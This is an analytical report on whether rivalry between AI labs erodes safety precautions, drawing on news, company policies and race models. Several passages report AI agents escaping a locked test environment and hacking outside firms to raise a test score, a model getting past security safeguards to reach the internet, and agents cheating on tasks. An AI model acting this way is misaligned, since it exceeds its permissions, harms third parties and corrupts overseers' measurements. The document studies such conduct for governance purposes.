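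The most direct reports of reduced safety precautions date from 2025. In the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, Criddle (2025) reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which came out in 2023. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

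Both accounts could be true. An automated test takes much less time, but it finds only the kinds of fault its designers thought to look for. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Companies have also published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, and published one about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model (Zeff, 2025, *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no such document, saying the model was not at the frontier. A late or missing document is weaker evidence than a shortened test, because a company can test a model properly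 and write up the results slowly, but nobody outside the company can check the testing until the results are published.

By 2026, weak precautions were causing visible accidents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to IFP, an American think tank, the agents also took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. IFP adds that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents.

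These accidents show that the precautions were inadequate, but not that rivalry was the reason. A developer without competitors could also have overestimated how secure its test environment was.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Written policies are better evidence about causes, because two companies have made their own precautions depend on what rivals do.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

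In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a careful state likewise drops some precautions when its rival takes fewer. But OpenAI has only reserved the right to do this, and its promise to announce any adjustment should let outsiders see whether it does.

Anthropic went further and removed a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

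Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

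The new policy still allows for a pause, but on different terms. Perrigo (2026), in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, reported that Anthropic promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, provides for regular risk reports with outside review, and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

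This is the strongest evidence for the first link, because a developer weakened a precaution and cited competition as a reason. Whether the developer's argument is right depends on how disasters happen. One company's caution achieves nothing by itself if any system can cause a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, but it can protect everyone if only the winner's precautions matter, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

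Anthropic's explanation may also be incomplete. The pledge was easy to keep in 2023, when dangerous capabilities seemed further away, and would have become harder to keep as models improved. Even a company without rivals might have dropped it at that point.

Companies also judge for themselves when they have crossed their own thresholds. Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company reaches it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's review of the company that Anthropic had probably met it already. Estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9 times,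 so either reading is defensible, and a company in a hurry has a reason to choose the later date.

### What employees asked governments to do

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing down, not to slow development immediately.

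The signatories' testimony about the pressure is fairly credible, because they see decisions that outsiders do not and many of them would probably lose money if their companies grew more slowly. But they described the pressure in general terms and gave no example of a skipped test. IFP, which put the number of signatories at more than 1,300, found that the letter offered no specific justification for its main claims about automated research. The signatories also chose to sign, so their number does not show what a typical employee thinks.

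The letter supports the claim that a company finds it hard to slow down alone. It is weaker evidence about precautions, since a company that did slow down might not spend the extra time on safety.

### When the leaders held back

In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model it could have sold, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI judged from public evidence that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

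The restriction is consistent with the race models in which a leader who is clearly ahead can be careful without losing the lead. If rivals were on the trend, Anthropic could wait two months and still be ahead in this skill. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up, because the selected organisations could use its model in the meantime and the announcement brought the company a great deal of attention.

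Delays in training are harder to explain with those models. OpenAI paused training after the breach in July. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got around security safeguards to reach the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. The public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict the opposite when the leaders are so close together.

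Some details make the decision look like a smaller sacrifice. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the delay, though far from all. Anthropic made the announcement three weeks after its latest releases and eleven days after its record share sale, so it had new products and plenty of money. The announcement also came twelve days after critics published a statement, now with more than 1,000 signatories, accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents that statement as a challenge to the company's safety branding.

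Amodei has said that Anthropic often gave up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term losses and sometimes does not. The public record seems to support this. The November delay is evidence that competition does not always prevent restraint, but a delay of six weeks is a small test. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a LessWrong writer expects that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for safety work when it most needs one.

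Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements it reached in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a White House accord has since encouraged similar steps across the industry.

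Evaluators make it harder for a company to cut precautions unnoticed. Admitting them is limited evidence that companies will put safety before speed, because it probably takes little time and evaluators do not make a company slow down. The redactions also matter, because in METR's earlier review of the pace of research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative.

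The two companies have begun to share some information that could help a competitor. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give rivals a clearer picture of its position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was responding in kind. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cooperate through responses of this sort, although a company sacrifices much less by publishing a graph than by giving up a lead.

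### Whether followers are less careful

If falling behind made developers careless, followers' models should behave worse than leaders'. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The table shows five of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
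| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three models at the top of Artificial Analysis' ranking cheated far less than the two at the bottom of this table. We would expect this if followers took fewer precautions, but also if weaker models cheated more because they could not complete the tasks honestly.

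Google's results support the second explanation, at least in part. Its two models differ by almost 55 percentage points, although Google built both under the same competitive pressure. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation and to Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. Google may also have put less effort into training it to behave well, so the comparison does not rule out a difference in care.

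Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing models of equal ability from leading and trailing companies, or by counting only the tasks that a model had shown it could complete honestly. If Grok still cheated far more often on those tasks, a difference in training would be the more likely reason. The result would not show whether its developer had taken less care because it was behind or simply because it cared less about cheating. The evidence from people in the simulated race was also too weak to settle whether falling behind makes players less careful.

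A model that rarely cheats on a test may still be unsafe. OpenAI's model cheated least in December, but in July OpenAI's unreleased models had hacked outside companies to improve a test score. The company may have corrected the problem since then. A more capable model may also be better at recognising a test, in which case a low rate of cheating would overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

### Whether safety costs speed

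The second link is the assumption that safety work slows a developer down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that companies already have reasons to build safe AI. Customers prefer products that work, courts can make companies pay for harm, and regulators can punish carelessness. But a company that takes extra care spends its own time and money while others share the benefit, so competition can lead it to invest too little in safety.

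Amodei recently disclosed that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens from the same teams. These employees would otherwise have been making the next model more capable or cheaper to run.

Computing power is scarce in the same way. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superintelligence. In Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received it and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI would have had little reason to refuse if nobody else in the company had wanted them.

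How much a company loses by a delay is harder to judge. With the values Gan uses, if a company falls six weeks behind two level rivals, its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to about 30.9%. That drop and the later arrival of its rewards lower the expected value of its stake by about 4%, before counting any gain in safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so investors did not react as if it had made such a sacrifice. They may have thought more care would protect the company from accidents and regulation, or they may have been responding to something else. One day's price is weak evidence, especially for a share that had been trading for less than two weeks.

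There is better evidence that some safety work pays for itself. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, then sold a model of the same class in June once it had safeguards it trusted. Rojas reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Faster work on safeguards therefore brought both the release and the revenue forward.

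Skimping on safety can also slow a company down. OpenAI's test environment failed in July, and the company had to stop training while it dealt with the consequences. If stronger containment would have taken less time than the pause, it would have saved OpenAI time overall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally", which suggests that he had not given much weight to the risk of such a delay beforehand.

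AI may also make precautions cheaper. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that could match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, using an automated system. Such a tool could let a company test more in less time, but the company could also use it to justify shorter tests, as OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times shows.

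Whether safety slows a developer down therefore depends on the kind of safety. Customers notice when a coding agent cheats, because the work it hands over is wrong, so a developer that prevents cheating has a better product to sell. Customers cannot see how well a company guards its unreleased models or how long it studies them before using them for research. The agents that escaped in July were still internal to OpenAI, so customers could not have rewarded stronger safeguards. These precautions are probably the most vulnerable to competition, and they also matter most to the safety argument.

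### How the companies would behave without rivals

All this evidence comes from companies that have rivals. Without seeing how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved alone, nobody can measure how much of their haste comes from the race. Comparing a company with its own past does not isolate the effect of competition either. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause and withdrew the promise in 2026. Stronger competition could have changed its policy, but so could its far more capable models, its higher revenue, or the absence of the regulation it had hoped for.

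A company without rivals might even take fewer precautions, because it would not have to compete for employees on safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to look responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

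Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. But he concedes that a "race to the bottom is very real", and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better practices, and considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* severely criticises the company but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' practices. The net effect of rivalry on precautions could differ between practices.

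The closest available comparison is between what a company does alone and what it would accept if the same rule bound every company. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei recommends that legislation require a wait of more than 60 days. If he considers the longer period right, the difference of more than 46 days is a rough measure of how much competition reduces caution. But Anthropic calls its waiting period an experiment, so it may be starting with a short one for practical reasons. Amodei might also be asking for more than he expects lawmakers to grant.

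## Ways of changing the contest, and what the models predict for them

A law that made every developer wait 60 days, as Amodei recommends, would change the contest, whereas Anthropic's own 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. Governments could also reduce the number of teams, shrink the prize, or help rivals see each other's progress. Almost all the evidence about these measures comes from models, and their predictions conflict for some of the measures.

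### Fewer teams

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, rules on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help "in some environments". These measures can also work against each other. In the earlier invented example of their model, five firms sharing a large pool of resources run a 28% risk of catastrophe. Cutting the pool to a tenth of its size lowers the risk to 26%, and merging the five firms into two lowers it to 21%. Doing both gives 24%, which is worse than the merger alone, because the two firms put a larger share of their resources into speed when they have fewer.

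Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources to work on safety as well as new capabilities.

The school also reports that a public project designed for safety could encourage private firms to be more cautious. In the example, this depends on where the project gets its resources. Suppose three private firms share the large pool, which gives a risk of 25%. The government then takes over one of them and spends a tenth of its resources on speed, so its AGI has a 10% risk. The other two firms now have one slow rival, and the risk from their AGI falls to about 23%. The overall risk falls to 20.5%.

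If the government instead adds a fourth project of the same size, the three private firms barely change their behaviour. The overall risk falls only to 23.5%, because such a cautious project wins just 12% of the time.

The main objection to having fewer teams is that it concentrates power. In the example, a safe AGI counts as a good outcome whoever controls it, but a single company or government with an obedient AGI might dominate everyone else, and no rival could stop it. Merging the last two firms reduces risk the most in the example, from 21% to 12%, but it also creates the greatest danger from concentrated power.

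### A smaller or shared prize

A windfall clause is a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AGI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way to distribute the benefits of AI for the common good. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan adapts the idea so that the losing team receives a share S of the prize. In the notation used earlier for Tan's model, a team then gains by releasing its AGI first only if

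V > I/((1 − 2S)p).

The share counts twice because it lowers the reward for being first and raises the reward for being second. Without sharing, the teams in the earlier example raced for any AGI worth more than 12.5, although the two together would gain only if it were worth more than 62.5. The share that makes these two values equal is

S = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D).

With p = 0.8, D = 100 and I = 10, the loser has to receive 40% of the prize. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the loser would have to receive about 49%. At 50%, no team would gain anything by being first.

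If the winner gave 40% of the prize to the public instead of its rival, the racing threshold would rise only from 12.5 to about 21. A clause that pays the public would therefore slow the race much less than one that pays the loser.

A smaller prize also lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. When the prize makes up a quarter of what the companies have at stake, instead of half, they cut research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Gan's formulas imply that a government could achieve this by taking two-thirds of the prize, or by dividing half of it equally among the three companies.

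Making the winner pay the losers would be difficult. Tan assumes that the first team to build AGI gains military and political dominance as well as money, and a team that dominant could refuse to share. A guaranteed payment to losers might also attract new teams, which would undo some of the benefit if extra teams make the race more dangerous.

### Liability for the first team

Tan's other measure is extra liability for a team that releases an unsafe AGI. In the earlier example, the right amount was 200, twice the loss that a catastrophe causes each team.

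Tan accepts that no company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that there might be nobody left to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that a developer deposit money before release, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account. The developer would lose the deposit if it released an AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed.

This design needs a smaller deposit than Tan's formula suggests. Under the formula, the developer pays only if its AGI proves unsafe, which happens a fifth of the time in the example. A guaranteed loss of 40 deters a team as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 200. For an AGI worth 30, a deposit of just over 14 is enough to remove the advantage of going first without a certificate.

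The deposit discourages racing only if certification is strict, because a developer that obtains a certificate keeps its deposit. There is no agreed test of whether an AGI is safe, and developers would press for the quickest test available. Tan also warns that a team might choose to forfeit its deposit if winning brought it total dominance, and so recommends combining liability with a shared prize.

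### Restraint by one company

A company could also slow down on its own and hope that others follow. According to UChicago Harris, the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predicts that competitors will slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. Gan finds that competitors respond only a little. The table compares one company's restraint with a rule that sets the same limit for all three companies.

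| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a company that almost stops its research achieves only 27% of what the common rule would. Gan's formulas imply that its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1%. Allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe, the expected value of its stake falls by about a fifth, while the value of each rival's stake more than doubles.

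If one company slows down slightly, its rivals could speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But an extra month's lead now also raises its chance of winning by more, which is a reason to speed up. With two companies, the first effect is always larger, so the rival slows down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a company keeps without winning, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. In Gan's baseline the prize is exactly three times what a company keeps without winning, so with three companies, rivals do not respond at all to a very small change.

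### A common rule

Under the common rule in the last row of the table, the expected value of each company's stake would more than triple. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because a limit on everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that asks for regulation may therefore be sincere even if it keeps racing until the regulation takes effect.

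A voluntary version of the rule would not last in Gan's model. If one company secretly went back to spending half of its computing power on research while the other two kept to the rule, Gan's formulas imply that it would win 96% of the time. The expected value of its stake would increase by about 40%, even though the risk of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 39%.

An agreement among companies could also break competition law, since competitors that agree to improve their products more slowly look a lot like a cartel. Gan notes that the US Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Gan also argues that rules on the pace of research differ from agreements on prices or output. A limit set by law would avoid most of this problem, but lawmakers would have to choose the right pace, and customers would wait longer for better AI.

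### Publishing every finding

Gan finds one other measure that would slow companies as much as the common rule. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear.

The hazard externality would disappear too. A company would still bear only a third of the extra danger from its research. But that research would move each of the three companies forward by a third as much, so the company would also get only a third of the benefit of arriving earlier. It would weigh the danger against the benefit in the same proportion as the whole industry does. In Gan's model, research falls to 0.06% of computing power, the same as under the common rule.

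Real publication would fall short of this. A company that published after three months would keep a three-month lead, and the most valuable findings would be the most tempting to hide. Gan also points out that foreign rivals could read the findings and might publish nothing in return. In the model, every company has the same computing power, but a real company with twice as many chips could still pull ahead using the same published methods.

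Gan's result applies to publishing how to build a system, not to publishing how capable it is. It therefore does not cover OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining figures, which show rivals how far along the two companies are without giving them the methods. Armstrong and colleagues' model does cover openness about capability, which in that model can make a race safer or more dangerous.

### Checking on rivals, including China

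A developer is more likely to keep to a limit if it can check that its rivals are keeping to it too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a safe pace only if each notices the other's cheating soon enough. Tan suggests monitoring developers' chips and requiring developers to undergo outside audits and show how their systems work inside.

Such checks would help most when AGI is still far off. A leader that knows its rival is years behind can ignore the threat of losing and keep working on safety.

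Tan expects the same knowledge to become dangerous near the end of the race, because a follower that sees the leader about to finish might release an unsafe AGI first. Tan calls this a breakout.

Tan's payoffs imply that this danger depends on how far behind the follower is in safety. Suppose the leader's AGI has a 0.9 probability of being safe and the follower's has 0.8. With the other values from the earlier example, the follower expects to lose 10 if the leader goes first and 6 if it goes first itself, so it breaks out. If the follower's AGI has only a 0.5 probability of being safe, it expects to lose 45 by going first, so it lets the leader win. A follower that judges its own safety accurately would therefore hold back unless it was close behind in safety, but one that overrates its safety might still break out.

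Checks between the United States and China would be harder than checks between companies in one country. Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, and no court could force either government to comply. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on this rivalry, doubts that traditional arms control would be adequate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an influential 2024 essay on the race to AGI, called an international safety treaty "fanciful".

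*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes Aschenbrenner's view. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a treaty has to punish cheating as well as detect it. But if each government would rather hold back when the other does, reliable checks might be enough. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two states were in this second position when a catastrophe was moderately worse than losing. Which case applies depends on how dangerous each government thinks AGI is. The post also cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, which suggests that American voters might accept some delay.

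A rule that bound only American companies could slow them only briefly before they lost their lead. Amodei estimates that they are ahead of Chinese models by no more than six to twelve months in most cases. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays AGI by at most twelve months still leaves a 47% risk of catastrophe, so American companies could give up their whole lead and still face a high risk.

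### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, covers safety checks but not speed. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. As Gan describes it, each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
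- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The one-page accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open whether later laws will require the same steps.

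Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from arriving early. In the model, the companies keep spending half of their computing power on research. The audits could still make AI safer if they led companies to do more safety work. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, a larger improvement than one company could achieve by almost stopping its research. But the companies would also raise capability research to 75%, using chips that had served customers, and so lose part of the benefit. With the same safety spending and a common rule on research, the probability would be about 4%.

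The accord does not require any such increase in safety spending, and the model does not measure how well audits find problems. Auditors might find a fault that a company had missed, which would reduce the danger without changing the company's budget. Audits could also help companies trust each other, but the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

Supporters argue that safety and commercial success go together. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies wanted customers to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". This is a good argument for precautions that customers can see, but a weaker one for those that protect unreleased models. Vice President Vance made clear that the administration would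 rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. A voluntary agreement that all six companies accept may be easier to strengthen later than a strict one that some refuse to sign. But the voluntary agreement could also weaken the case for a law if politicians conclude that the problem is solved. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and according to Basu he treated the accord as if it had solved the problem.

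The original text had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met with the companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

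It is too early to test Gan's prediction. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay after signing, but the accord did not require the delay, and one company's decision does not show that the industry has slowed down.

Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and checks could make a later speed limit easier to enforce, and the G20 includes China. But the listed subjects don't include a speed limit, so Gan's objection to the accord would apply to the compact too.

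### Whether a careful developer should race

Some people who fear AGI argue instead that a careful developer should try to build it first, because a careless one might otherwise win the race. Tan finds versions of this argument in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. Each has justified building AI partly by the danger of leaving it to someone else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful team that does not race has a 30% chance of winning, and a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A careless team wins the other 70% of the time, with a 50% risk. The overall risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%. The careful team can double its chance of winning by racing, but this may also change how careful both teams are, and the overall risk depends on both effects.

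| What the careful team does | Its chance of winning | Risk if it wins | Risk if the careless team wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not race | 30% | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| Races without losing any care | 60% | 10% | 50% | 26% |
| Races and becomes less careful | 60% | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| Races, and both become less careful | 60% | 25% | 60% | 39% |

Racing by the careful team greatly reduces the risk if it changes only who wins. Including the effect of the team's own haste removes most of that benefit, and including its rival's response removes the rest. In the last row, racing reduces the risk only if the careful team wins at least 63% of the time.

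The case for racing is strongest when a lead lets the careful team slow down before the most dangerous steps. If that team raced early but then used its lead to reduce its own risk to 15%, the overall risk would be 33%, even with a more reckless rival. Gan's model also gives some support for racing, because at its baseline values rivals hardly respond to a small change in one company's speed. Amodei argues that a leading developer can also influence regulation and other companies' practices. For a government, the case may also depend on who would control a safe AGI, since a democracy might fear an authoritarian rival's success as well as its mistakes.

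But the careless team may also sincerely believe that it is the careful one. If it speeds up enough to restore its original 70% chance of winning, while both teams keep the higher risks, the overall risk rises to almost 50%. In Tan's model, a team that thinks it is safer than its rival has more reason to race as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that racing serves the interests of major developers, and of powerful nations in particular. They argue that this view underestimates the risks of racing, overestimates what the winner would gain, and neglects the alternatives. The first objection is decisive in the last row of the example if racing makes either team even slightly less careful than the table assumes. The second objection matters more to a government that wants power or wealth than to a developer that only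 wants to prevent a catastrophe.

The third objection changes the comparison, because the table assumes that the careful team must either race or hold back alone. If an agreement lowered the careless team's risk from 50% to 30% without changing who wins, the overall risk would be 24%, lower than in any row of the table.

An agreement might fail, and the careful team would then face a 38% risk again. If racing could lower the risk to 33% at best, and would make an agreement impossible, the team should seek an agreement only if its chance of success was above about 36%. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of treaties would put the chance far lower. But if racing would bring the risk to 39%, as in the last row, the careful team should hold back even if an agreement has no chance of success.
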